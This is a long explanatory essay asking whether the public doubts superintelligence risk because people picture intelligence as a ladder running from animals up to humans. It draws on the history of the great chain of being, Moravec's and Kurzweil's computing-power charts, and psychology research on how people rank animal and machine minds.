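# Why superintelligence risk is hard to grasp: the intuition that intelligence runs from animals up to humans

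## What the explanation claims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the word "superintelligence" familiar, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Some researchers think that AI companies could build such a machine within years and that it could kill everyone. To explain why other people find this hard to take seriously, these researchers often say that people picture intelligence as a line running from simple animals up to humans, with the cleverest humans at the top. A machine that has caught up with humans then seems to be almost at the top.

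When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the company's successive models to students. He said GPT-3 had felt to him like a high school student and GPT-4 like a college student (Philstar, 2025), while GPT-5 "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic" (Fortune, 2025). Because no degree ranks above the doctorate, a newspaper reader might naturally conclude that AI has already climbed most of the scale and that any remaining improvements will be small.

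Comparisons between AI models and students are imprecise, and people have placed the same model at different levels. According to Digital Trends, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and expected PhD-level intelligence to come later, only for specific tasks. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, recounts that the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-3 to an elementary schooler. Brock objects that grades measure something only if preschool and high school are points along a single dimension. A reader who accepts the comparison assumes this without noticing, and also assumes that the scale ends where the school system does.

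AI systems have improved since GPT-5. As of December 2026, the strongest ones often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and this year they solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Their abilities are still uneven, and no public system outperforms people at virtually everything.

### Intelligence and the argument for risk

In these debates, intelligence means success at reaching goals across many kinds of task. Legg and Hutter, in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, define it as an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a dog or a program. Breadth matters as much as success, so a superb chess program has little intelligence by this definition, because it reaches only one goal in one environment.

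An IQ score would not serve the purpose because it measures how a person performs relative to a group of other people, with the average set at 100. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and that the comparison group would change with every advance in technology. They wanted an absolute measure that could cover "humans, dogs, flies, robots" alike.

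Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the word "intelligence" in much the same way. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would end in human extinction. On the book's website, in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, they apply the word to what a system can do, not to the processes inside it. A companion page, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, compares "intelligence" with "engine". A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have very little in common, but both turn energy into motion. By this definition, a machine can count as intelligent even if it reaches its results by unhuman means. The definition also does not mention humans, so it gives no reason to expect intelligence to stop at the level of the best human.

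The phrase "virtually all" in the definition of superintelligence excludes a program that only plays chess, and it covers more than science and calculation. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that came before the book, Bostrom (2009) used "intelligence" to mean creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as book-smarts. A superintelligence would therefore be better than people at persuading, planning and inventing things.

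The argument for risk goes roughly as follows. Humans owe their position on Earth to their intelligence, not to their muscles or teeth. Machines could become more intelligent than humans, since there is no reason for progress to stop at the human level. A superintelligent machine would very likely pursue goals, and its developers could not ensure, with present methods, that it had the right ones. If its goals were wrong, people would be in its way and would lose. *The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent this outcome, presents the argument in about this order and gives human extinction as the expected result.

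Part of this argument concerns how high intelligence can go, and the rest concerns goals and control. A person could accept everything about the scale of intelligence and still think that developers will manage to build a machine with the goals they intend. In 2009, Bostrom called it an open question whether the consequences would be for the better or the worse. A mistaken picture of the scale could therefore explain some of the public's doubts, but not all of them.

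### The four steps

Spelled out, the explanation runs like this:

1. People picture intelligence as a line that starts with simple animals (a fruit fly will do as an example) and rises to humans.
2. They put the best humans at or near the end of the line.
3. They measure machines on the same line.
4. They infer that a machine near the human level has little left to gain, and so they discount the risk.

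The best-known statements of the idea support some of these steps better than others. In a 2015 TED talk, excerpted on the website of CSER, a research centre at Cambridge, Bostrom said that most people have a picture with the village idiot at one end and someone like Albert Einstein far over at the other. Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, had already drawn the same everyday scale for his lecture audiences. Neither cites a survey showing that most people picture intelligence this way.

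The line that Bostrom and Yudkowsky attribute to ordinary people has no animals on it. Mice and chimpanzees appear only on the line they offer as a correction, where all of humanity fits into a short stretch. For a version that includes animals and puts Einstein far out at the upper end, Yudkowsky credits a remark by the researcher Carl Shulman, but Shulman was talking about "some academics who talk about transhumanism", which is weak evidence for a claim about people in general. The claim may still be true, because people have long ranked animals below humans, and it would be odd if that habit had no influence on how they think about machines. But the usual sources mostly assert that people think in terms of an animal-to-human scale, rather than showing that they do.

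Yudkowsky was not sure why he found superintelligence easier to imagine than his listeners did. He partly credited science fiction, where he came across the idea of a planet-sized brain at age twelve. But he also knew people who never read science fiction and could imagine such minds perfectly well, and fans who could not, and he said he wished he knew what made the difference.

The practice of measuring machines on the line is better documented, at least among people who work on AI. Altman and Murati both did it in public. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper that criticises the linear scale, gives a more technical example. Researchers call a system "narrow AI" if it handles a fixed set of tasks, and they place it below humans on the scale even when it beats humans at those tasks. They can keep using the scale despite such results because it combines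 many separate abilities into one overall position.

The inference in the last step matters most for public opinion. It is also the inference that a lecturer's impression supports least, because it is harder for a lecturer to see why an audience is unmoved than to see that it is.

### Four beliefs that people run together

Someone who thinks that AI will never go far beyond humans may have any of several things in mind. It helps to keep four of them apart:

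- Ceiling: nothing can be more intelligent than the best humans.
- Little room: something can be, but not by much.
- Slowness: past the human level, progress must take many decades.
- Harmlessness: a machine much more intelligent than humans would do them no serious harm.

These four reasons to relax are logically distinct, though they are easy to treat as a single attitude. The first two contradict each other, and evidence against one of the four may not weaken the other three.

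Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* claims that intelligence has a ceiling near the human level, but it also discusses the dangers of advanced AI. The two are consistent, because machines could be dangerous without being cleverer than humans. Bostrom's 2009 essay notes that artificial intellects are easy to copy, and that each copy starts with everything its predecessors knew. A million copies of a first-rate engineer, working day and night, could be a serious threat. A ceiling also doesn't determine when machines will reach it, which might be next year. The article draws on the biologist John Maynard Smith, who counted human language among the eight great transitions in the history of life, and it remarks that this looks bizarre only if one views intelligence as a continuous spectrum. Its belief in a ceiling therefore doesn't come from the animal-to-human scale, although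 the four steps trace such beliefs to that scale.

A political forecaster who thinks elections are mostly luck might believe there is little room above human ability. On this view, even a perfect mind would predict elections only slightly better than the best pollsters do, and the forecaster suspects that much of life is like that. The same person can expect machines to reach the limit within two years, so the belief doesn't imply slow progress. It doesn't imply that the machines would be harmless either, because a slight edge in every negotiation and trade, repeated millions of times, could shift a great deal of power.

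Slow progress does not limit how far machines could eventually surpass humans. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers, gives an example on a made-up scale that puts a rat at 10, a chimpanzee at 30, the village idiot at 60, an average person at 100 and Einstein at 200. If machines gain two points a year, they need fifty years to get from the average person to Einstein, and seventy more to reach 340, which is as far above Einstein as Einstein is above the village idiot. The FAQ rejects this scenario on the grounds that the spacing is wrong, but the scenario is coherent, and anyone who believes it still expects superintelligence to arrive, though late and with plenty of warning.

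People who actually argue that progress will be slow tend to focus on self-improvement. On the economics site Econlib, one sceptic disputes the prediction that a clever machine would make itself ever cleverer. The sceptic argues that people with high IQs do not get smarter over time, even if they devote their lives to studying intelligence, and that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off. The comparison with people is weak, because a program may be able to rewrite its own code, while a person cannot rewrite their own brain. The point about levelling off is fair, but the process could level off a little above Einstein or very far above. The argument is therefore about speed, and does not show that there is little room above human intelligence. Slow progress would not imply safety either. Bostrom thought that the transition to superintelligence would be pivotal whether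 it came abruptly or gradually.

A person can also believe that AI could reach any level of intelligence and still dispute the danger. The commentator Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, comes close to this. He assumes a machine vastly more intelligent than humans, with goals incompatible with theirs, and asks why it would exterminate them. It could negotiate, make itself indispensable, or leave Earth for the rest of the Solar System, where there is far more matter and energy. But he also lists manipulating people as an option and says he shares the general concern, so he doesn't go as far as calling the machine harmless. Someone who thinks wisdom and kindness always grow with intelligence could go further, expecting superintelligence next year, with no upper limit, and looking forward to it.

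Many sceptics hold none of the four. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says that today's AI companies cannot build superintelligence because nobody knows how, and that many key technical innovations are missing. This is a claim about engineering, and its truth does not depend on whether intelligence has an upper limit. As the title shows, Newport still worries about what the companies are doing. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the picture of AI as a separate and potentially superintelligent species, but they expect it to matter in the way that electricity and the internet did. The philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that each claim in what he calls the superintelligence perspective combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed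 and scale. Someone can accept the direction and doubt the rest. It would be mistaken, and slightly insulting, to assume that all such people are misled by a bad mental picture.

### Two questions

The explanation claims both that the picture of intelligence running from animals up to humans is mistaken and that people hold this picture and reason from it. Evidence for one claim does not support the other. The picture could be wrong even if hardly anybody believes it. It could also be popular and roughly right, in which case the public's doubts about superintelligence risk would need no special explanation.

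Critics of the popular picture of intelligence disagree about what is wrong with it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky keep the single scale running from animals up to humans, but they say that humans take up a small part of it and that it extends far beyond them. Others reject the scale altogether. The writer Kevin Kelly, for example, says on his website, The Technium, that there is no ladder of intelligence, and he challenges anyone to put a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus in the correct ascending order. If Kelly is right, the corrected scale is as wrong as the popular one, and some of the argument for risk will need to be restated without it.

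A person can hold this picture of intelligence without reasoning from it. Someone asked to draw a scale of intelligence might well put a fly at the bottom and Einstein at the top, then never think of the drawing when discussing AI. By autumn 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters that they worried about AI and human survival, which is a problem for a theory of why people don't worry. The theory could still explain why some people remain unworried, or why worry stays shallow. It would gain support if people who place the best humans near the top of the scale were less concerned than people who don't, and if changing only that picture made them more concerned.

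## The ranking of living things from low to high, from Aristotle to charts of computing power

People ranked living things long before anyone tried to measure intelligence. In the fourth century BC, Aristotle arranged animals by how perfect he thought they were, judging this partly by how developed their young are at birth. Humans and other animals that bear live young ranked high, egg-layers ranked lower, and near the bottom were creatures such as sponges, which seemed to him half plant. The historian Arthur Lovejoy found eleven grades in this scheme in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936), the classic account of the subject. He also pointed out that Aristotle knew an animal could rank high by one test and low by another, and did not insist on a single order for everything. Later writers tended to overlook this and put all living things in one order.

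### A chain with angels on it

Medieval and early modern thinkers extended the ranking to everything that exists. Lovejoy identified three ideas in their "great chain of being": every kind of thing that could exist does exist, there are no gaps between neighbouring kinds, and all kinds form a single ranking from least to most perfect. *Great chain of being* (2019) describes one version that starts with God and runs down through angels, demons, the stars and the moon to kings, princes, nobles and commoners. It continues down through wild animals, tame animals, trees, other plants, precious stones, metals and other minerals.

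The great chain of being ranked rubies above lead and kings above dukes, but not on the basis of intelligence. More importantly, it placed humans in the middle.

The old ranking of creatures continued above humans, so if it shapes how people think about machines, it should have made them comfortable with the idea of minds far above their own. This makes it harder to use the ranking to explain why people doubt superintelligence. Some writers did infer from the chain of being that such minds exist. John Locke argued in 1690 that there are probably far more kinds of creature above us than below us. In the 1730s, Alexander Pope imagined superior beings looking at Isaac Newton much as people look at an ape. Pope's image is very close to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's corrected scale, where humans occupy only a short range.

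The comparison is limited because nobody expected to build an angel, and a believer may think that God's mind differs from ours in kind, not just in degree. But the chain does show that people can rank creatures from low to high without putting humans at the top.

### How humans came to the top

Humans were at the top of Aristotle's list because it was a list of animals. They reached the top of longer lists when naturalists stopped including anything supernatural. In 1745, the Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet published a ladder of natural things with fire, air and water on its lowest steps and monkeys, apes and humans on its highest. The ranks above humans probably disappeared gradually as the subject passed from theology to natural history, without anyone deciding to put humans at the top.

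The chain of being had been an order in which each creature had a permanent place. In the nineteenth century, early evolutionists such as Jean-Baptiste Lamarck turned it into a history of progress, in which simple forms of life gradually became more complex.

George Romanes, a younger friend of Darwin's, applied this idea to minds. In *Mental Evolution in Animals* (1883), he assigned groups of animals to numbered levels and matched each level with the age at which a human child reaches it. He placed apes and dogs at the level of a fifteen-month-old child, and birds at that of an eight-month-old. Murati did much the same when she compared GPT-3 to a toddler. According to *early comparative psychology*, a chapter of an online textbook, researchers who studied animal minds from Darwin's day until about the 1930s implicitly assumed that species could be placed on one scale of intelligence.

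### Why biologists rejected the ladder

Species evolve by branching from common ancestors. Humans and chimpanzees, for example, descend from an ancestor that was neither, and both lineages have kept evolving since they split. The same is true of cats and rats, and of any other two living species, so a lizard is a distant cousin of ours, not an earlier stage of us.

In a psychology textbook, Dewey (2007) explains that each species thinks in its own way, and that there is no reason to expect their abilities to form a smooth progression. Putting a rat, a cat, a monkey and a human in a row wrongly suggests that a slightly smarter rat would think like a cat, and that a smart monkey would think like a dull human.

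Dewey takes the point from William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell, who in 1969 criticized other comparative psychologists for assuming that living animals can be arranged along a "phylogenetic scale". They called the scale a relic of Aristotle's. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman, for example, had written in 1965 about what happens "as we ascend the phyletic scale", though his own results did not fit a single scale very well. His turtles behaved like fish on visual problems and more like rats on spatial ones, so a turtle's rank depended on the task.

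Evolution could have produced organisms as complex as humans without any general tendency toward complexity, so human complexity doesn't by itself support the idea of a ladder. Life cannot be simpler than some minimum, and it started close to that minimum. If lineages then change at random, some will end up very complex, while the most common forms of life stay simple. Some biologists do think that complexity tends to increase, but many lineages have become simpler, such as tapeworms, which have lost their digestive systems, and cave animals that have lost their eyes.

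Some biologists still describe living things as "lower" or "higher". In 2013 Emanuele Rigato and Alessandro Minelli, two biologists at the University of Padua, published a study of how often this happens. They searched 67,413 articles published between 2005 and 2010 in 16 leading journals, including *Science* and *Nature*. They looked for "lower" or "higher" followed by any of fourteen words, such as "plants", "vertebrates" or "primates", and checked each sentence to remove false hits. They found such phrases in 1,287 articles, or 1.91%. The rate was higher in some journals that specialise in evolution, and reached 6.14% in *Molecular Biology and Evolution*.

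The 2% rate is hard to interpret. It understates how often biologists use such words when they have the opportunity, because most biology papers never compare distant groups of organisms. But "higher plants" is an established name for plants with internal vessels, and a botanist can use it without believing that evolution aims at anything, so Rigato and Minelli's word counts don't show what biologists believe. They do show that specialists still use this vocabulary, which makes it plausible that the public does too, but Rigato and Minelli did not study the public. Experiments on how people rank minds are better evidence about the public.

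Some scientists still defend levels. Greenberg, replying to Hodos and Campbell, defends the idea of improvement through evolution and a modified version of the ladder made up of "integrative levels". Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, sorts vertebrate intelligence into four levels: rodent, primate, human and cetacean (the group that includes whales and dolphins). The list ends with cetaceans rather than humans. He argues that the levels differ in how the brain is organised as well as in how much of it there is.

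I think the biologists are right that the ladder is wrong as a history of life, but this does not show that animals cannot be ranked by what they can do. A chimpanzee can solve many problems that a fruit fly cannot, and this would be true whatever the shape of their family tree. Whether all such abilities combine into one quantity is a separate question, and Kevin Kelly and others say they do not.

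People who accept evolution may also make a different mistake. Masley (2026), in *The unlearned lessons of evolution*, complains that many people treat evolution as an interesting fact about their distant ancestors and still talk as if real understanding or creativity could not come from physical parts. Someone who thinks this way isn't ranking humans above other species so much as leaving human minds off the scale, and might doubt that a machine could think at all, even if the scale extended far above humans. If this attitude is common, it is a rival explanation for the public's doubts.

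### Charts of computing power

Pharyngula's *Biology don't care* (2026) accuses AI advocates of using concepts from evolutionary biology crudely and ignorantly. Some of them have ranked living things from low to high. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who spent years comparing machines with animals, likened factory machinery without computers to single-celled organisms and the best computer-controlled robots to simple invertebrates in *The Universal Robot* (1991).

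He later put numbers on the comparison, as Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, explains. He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that do some of the same work. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take

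1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The human brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied by 100,000 and got 100 million MIPS. Spread over the brain's 100 billion neurons, this comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. A housefly, with 100,000 neurons, gets 100 MIPS.

Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, used such figures to forecast four generations of robots:

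| Animal | MIPS | What the robot could do |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 | Simple chores, exactly as programmed |
| Mouse | 100,000 | Learn from reward and punishment |
| Monkey | 5 million | Rehearse actions in a mental simulation |
| Human | 100 million | Reason abstractly and generalise |

He expected machines to match the lizard by 2010 and the human by 2040, and wrote that this path "roughly recapitulates the evolution of human intelligence", but ten million times faster.

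The inventor Ray Kurzweil drew the best-known chart of this kind. It shows how many calculations per second $1,000 will buy, and marks the levels of an insect brain, a mouse brain, a human brain and all human brains together. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049.

These ladders continue past humans. On Moravec's figures, going from a monkey to a human takes a twentyfold increase in computing power, the same as going from a lizard to a mouse. If computing power doubles every year, as he thought it was doing in the late 1990s, either step takes a little over four years, and nothing in the chart suggests that the next twentyfold increase would take longer. Moravec was sure that his fourth-generation robots would outperform people at everything. So the writers on AI who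 took up the animal-to-human scale most enthusiastically did not conclude that intelligence tops out at humans, as the scale supposedly leads people to do.

### What the charts leave out

The computing power assigned to each rung is uncertain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his estimate for the human brain rose from one trillion operations per second in the 1970s to 10 trillion in the 1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s. The last increase came from scaling up his estimate for the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. Kurzweil's 2001 figure was 200 times higher, at 20,000 trillion, though *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to one of his later books, halves it. Kurzweil replied that such differences hardly matter, since repeated doubling soon makes up for them. He is right about the timing, because with yearly doubling, an error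 of a factor of 100 delays the forecast by less than seven years.

The more serious problem is that operations per second don't measure ability. Moravec gives the example of EQP, a program that in 1996 proved an algebra conjecture mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran on a 50-MIPS computer, which by his conversion has half the computing power of a housefly's brain. Scaling by brain size would also rank sperm whales well above humans, because their brains weigh about five times as much.

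Kurzweil held that intelligence requires the right software as well as enough hardware. Hardware performance can also be measured in more than one way. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* proposes comparing brains and computers by how fast they move information internally, because a machine could be fast at arithmetic but slow at communication between its parts.

*Singularity missed* (2024), a sceptical blog post, questions whether it makes sense to put brains on a chart of computers, and argues that Kurzweil's predictions, starting with the one about insect brains, were already at least 23 years late. This is too harsh on the hardware forecasts. By 2025 the fastest graphics cards for home computers could do about 100 trillion calculations per second, roughly what Moravec had forecast for 2030. But the ladder was wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive. Moravec expected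 housework first and abstract reasoning last, yet by 2023 chatbots could write essays and pass law exams, while general-purpose household robots were still prototypes.

### Mice, cats and machines

People still compare AI with animals to measure its progress, and the results depend heavily on what they measure. In 2007 researchers from IBM and the University of Nevada simulated a crude version of half a mouse brain, with 8 million neurons, at a tenth of its natural speed. Two years later IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. Yet in 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that we would need at least a hint of how to design a machine smarter than a house cat before worrying urgently about controlling machines much smarter than us.

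The two claims are compatible because IBM was counting simulated neurons, which did none of the things that cats do, while LeCun was talking about understanding the physical world and planning actions in it.

LeCun's remark uses the animal-to-human scale in a way that is missing from the four steps. It is reassuring because it places machines far down the scale, rather than near the top. Moravec had met this argument in the 1990s, when many AI researchers thought that human-level machines were centuries away because computers had taken fifty years to reach the level of an insect. He answered that for thirty of those years, the computers available to AI programs had been stuck at about 1 MIPS. Going from a housefly's 100 MIPS to a human's 100 million MIPS is a millionfold increase, which takes only about twenty doublings.

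LeCun's argument also assumes that cats are below humans in every way that matters, so a machine must surpass a cat before it can match a human. Machines have not developed in that order. A system that solves famous open problems in mathematics may still be worse than a cat at finding its way around an unfamiliar house.

In the same 1998 paper, Moravec gave a better picture than his ladder. He described human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the high peaks. Computers are like a flood slowly covering this landscape. The peaks are the abilities that evolution has spent longest perfecting, and animals do many of them well too. He expected the flood to cover the peaks within another half century.

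## How people rank minds and judge growth

If people think of intelligence as a scale running from animals up to humans, their ratings of animal intelligence should reflect it. Nakajima (1992), in *Evaluation of Animal "Intelligence" by University Students*, had 117 students score sixty kinds of animals on a 100-point scale. The students' ranking ran roughly from the amoeba up to the chimpanzee, much like the "phylogenetic scale" that Hodos and Campbell wanted psychologists to give up.

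The students departed from that order in several places. They put the Japanese monkey above the gorilla and the orangutan, and scored dogs and dolphins as high as primates. They rated birds that mimic sounds above other birds, social insects above other insects, and the shark, a fish, above the mole, a mammal. They seem to have started with a rough ladder and then adjusted it for what they knew about particular animals. If people judge machines the same way, an impressive performance by a chatbot could lead them to rank it higher without changing their general theory of intelligence.

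Response times are less direct but more telling evidence of how people think. When people judge from memory which of two animals is larger, they answer faster for a cat and a moose than for a cat and a fox. This is an example of the symbolic distance effect, in which people compare two remembered items faster the further apart the items are on the dimension being judged. A common explanation is that people remember each item's position only roughly, so they easily confuse neighbours. In 1977 the psychologists Banks and Flora found the same effect when people compared animals by intelligence.

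Amrhein, McDaniel and Waddill (2002) found the same effect in *Revisiting the Picture-Superiority Effect in Symbolic Comparisons*. They had 22 undergraduates rate 89 animals on nine-point scales for eight adjectives, including "smart" and "dumb", and used the ratings to build 32 pairs. In some pairs the animals' ratings on the relevant attribute differed by 1.33 points on average, and in others by 3.44. The researchers then timed people judging which animal in a pair was smarter, dumber, fiercer, softer and so on. People were quicker when the ratings were further apart, and it made no significant difference whether they saw the animals' names or drawings.

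The effect depends on people treating the items as ranked. Khemlani (2023), in *How people mentally represent order and equivalence*, describes experiments by Ulrich von Hecker and colleagues that compared different relations between items. People showed the usual effect with a ranking relation such as "older than", but the effect reversed with "is from the same city", which groups items without ranking them. Judgments of animal intelligence show the usual effect, so people probably use some kind of order when they make them.

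This supports the explanation less than it seems to. People have to put animals in order to say which is smarter, and they may construct that order on the spot. They also show the symbolic distance effect when they compare textures, and a ranking by softness probably doesn't shape how they see the world. Amrhein and colleagues mention an older suggestion that people answer some of these questions from remembered phrases, such as "chimps are smart" and "worms are dumb", in which case they might not use a mental ranking at all.

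Amrhein and colleagues took most of their animals from an earlier list and left out "human". Nakajima's order, as he summarizes it, ends with the chimpanzee. So these experiments support the idea that people rank animals by intelligence, but they give no evidence about whether people put the best humans at or near the top end of the scale.

When researchers do include humans, people often see a gap between humans and other animals rather than a gradual rise. Holmes, in *Public Perceptions of Animal Thinking*, asked 241 psychology students and 148 members of the public how reasonable it was to credit a child, a dog, a cat, a bird or a fish with each of twelve mental abilities. Participants credited all five with simple thinking but only the child with complex thinking. Holmes was repeating a 1993 survey, and the new participants rated animals more highly than the earlier ones had, so the gap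 may be shrinking. People who see a gap might doubt AI for a different reason from people who see a gradual rise, because they may think machines belong below the gap with the animals, however much the machines improve.

### Why differences between people may look large

Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that the public places the village idiot and Einstein far apart on the scale of intelligence. Research on judgment suggests two reasons people might do this even if the gap is small compared with the whole range of possible minds.

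A reference point is a familiar item against which people judge others, and differences near it look larger. In 1982 the psychologists Holyoak and Mah asked students in Michigan to imagine themselves on either the Pacific or the Atlantic coast and to judge distances between cities across the United States. Each group judged the cities on its imagined side of the country to be further apart than the other group did. Saul Steinberg joked about the same effect in his 1976 cover for *The New Yorker*, in which a couple of Manhattan blocks take up about half the picture and the rest of the country is a small rectangle across the river.

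If people judge intelligence by comparison with themselves and their acquaintances, the difference between a slow colleague and a brilliant one will look large, and the difference between a mouse and a rat will look negligible. Likewise, a machine ten times as capable as Einstein should look much like one a thousand times as capable, because both are far beyond anyone we know.

Holyoak and Mah moved their students' reference point for cities just by asking them to imagine standing somewhere else. Pope did something similar for his readers when he described superior beings looking down at Newton. If reference points for intelligence are as easy to move as those for cities, a sentence or two might make the gap between the village idiot and Einstein seem smaller to a reader, at least for a while.

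The other reason comes from Allen Parducci, a psychologist who in the 1960s worked out how ratings depend on the cases a person has in mind. In one of his demonstrations, students judged the same minor misdeeds more leniently when the rest of the list was nasty than when it was mild. According to his range-frequency theory, a rating is a compromise between two quantities:

- Range value: how far the item lies between the lowest and highest cases, or (item − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest).
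- Frequency value: what share of the other cases rank below it, or (rank − 1) ÷ (number of cases − 1), counting ranks from the bottom.

The theory allows the two to have different weights. With equal weights, the rating is just their average.

The five made-up scores in the *Superintelligence FAQ*, which run from 10 for a rat to 200 for Einstein and put an average person at 100, show how this works. The average person's range value is (100 − 10) ÷ (200 − 10) = 0.47. Three of the other four cases rank lower, so the frequency value is 0.75. The average of the two is 0.61, or 61 out of 100. Now suppose the person doing the rating learns of a machine that scores 1,000. The average person's range value falls to (100 − 10) ÷ (1,000 − 10) = 0.09 and the frequency value to 0.6, for a rating of 35. The other ratings change as follows:

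| Case | Score | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Chimpanzee | 30 | 18 | 11 |
| Village idiot | 60 | 38 | 23 |
| Average person | 100 | 61 | 35 |
| Einstein | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Machine | 1,000 | – | 100 |

Einstein's rating has fallen by half, although his intelligence has not changed, and the gap between him and the average person has shrunk from 39 points to 15.

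The frequency value matters too, because most of the minds we think about are human. If someone's examples are a fly with a score of 0, a dog with 50, and eight people spread between 90 and 100, the people take up a tenth of the range but fill eight of the ten ranks, so their frequency values run from 0.22 to 1. When range and frequency values are weighted equally, the eight people spread over about 44% of the rating scale, more than four times their share of the range. This is close to the mistake that Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe, and it requires no theory about where intelligence ends, only that most of the examples are human.

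Applying either idea to superintelligence is an inference. The students in Holyoak and Mah's study judged distances on a map, and Parducci built his theory on ratings of things people could see or read about. An imagined machine may not extend a person's range as a real example does, though by 2026 more than a billion people were using AI, so they had a real example to think about.

Ratings may also change without any change in belief. After hearing about the machine, someone may call Einstein's intelligence "middling" instead of "enormous" and still believe the same things about what Einstein could do. The ratings in the table would change even for someone who had known all the scores from the start but had not been thinking about the machine. To explain why people doubt the risk, the theory would have to apply to what they think machines can do, as well as to the words they use.

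People may also have good reasons for attending to small differences between humans. Employers, voters and teachers choose among people, not between people and animals. They can focus on this narrow range and still understand how widely intelligence varies, just as a doctor whose thermometer runs from 35 to 42 degrees knows that temperatures go far higher.

### One dimension or several

To rate intelligence is to assume that it is one thing. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reports two dimensions in how people judge minds more broadly. The online survey had thirteen characters, among them a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a five-month-old baby, an adult woman, a dead woman, a robot and God. Respondents compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on either a single mental capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans, or a personal judgment, such as which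 character they liked more. The team analysed 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people, covering eighteen capacities and six personal judgments.

They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups capacities on which the characters rank in much the same order. Eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain and joy, formed a group they called Experience. They called the other group Agency, and its seven capacities were self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought.

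Agency is closer to intelligence than Experience is. In *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016) report a large web survey that used a different kind of questionnaire, which avoided asking whether a robot can feel hungry. They also found two dimensions, which they named "emotion" and "intelligence" and matched with Experience and Agency, respectively.

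Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, objected that a person who spends a whole survey comparing characters on one capacity, such as joy, never has to think about how joy relates to pain. They instead had each participant judge one being on forty capacities. In the first study, 200 people judged a beetle and 205 judged a robot. The researchers chose these two because people disagree about what beetles and robots can do, and those disagreements reveal which abilities people think belong together. A second study repeated the first with 406 participants, and in a third, 200 people judged both side by side. The fourth had 431 participants and covered 21 beings and objects, from an adult human to a stapler.

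All four studies produced three groups of abilities. "Body" included hunger, pain and tiredness, "heart" included pride, guilt and telling right from wrong, and "mind" included remembering, seeing and working toward a goal. When Weisman and colleagues used Gray and colleagues' original method, they again found Experience and Agency. They concluded that Gray and colleagues had found how people compare beings, while their own studies showed how people divide up mental life. The comparison of beings is more relevant to ranking machines against animals and humans.

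In the first three studies, people who thought that the beetle or robot could do computations tended to deny that it could feel hunger or pain. On a correlation-like measure that runs from −1 to 1, the link between these judgments was between −0.73 and −0.79. People seem to treat doing sums as a sign that something is a machine, although in a school exam it would count as a sign of intelligence. The link weakened to −0.40 in the fourth study, which added people and animals.

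Other researchers think that a single dimension is enough. In *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022) criticized earlier studies for using few beings and for having most participants judge only one being or one capacity. They had psychology students in Sydney rate 40 entities (43 in the last study) on every capacity, including a rock, a virus, a mouse, a gorilla, the iPhone's Siri, Google, God and an adult human. In each of their four samples, of 37, 39, 38 and 156 students, one dimension accounted for between 80% and 85% of the variation. On that dimension, a rock ranked near the bottom and an adult human near the top.

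This is the best evidence that ordinary people have something like the scale in the four steps. The samples were small, the participants were students aged about 19 or 20, and the four studies together used only eleven capacities, compared with Weisman and colleagues' forty. Tzelios and colleagues acknowledge that more capacities might have produced more dimensions. They cite a survey of forty capacities in 36 kinds of wild animal that found two dimensions, one emotional and one cognitive. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which surveys Americans about AI, lists published schemes with one, two, three and five dimensions.

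The studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. The survey by Gray and colleagues is famous for finding two dimensions, but one of them, Experience, accounted for 88% of the variation, and the other, Agency, for only 8%. The 88% comes from dividing 15.85, a measure of Experience's weight as a factor, by the eighteen capacities. Agency's weight was 1.46, not far above the usual cut-off of 1 for keeping a factor.

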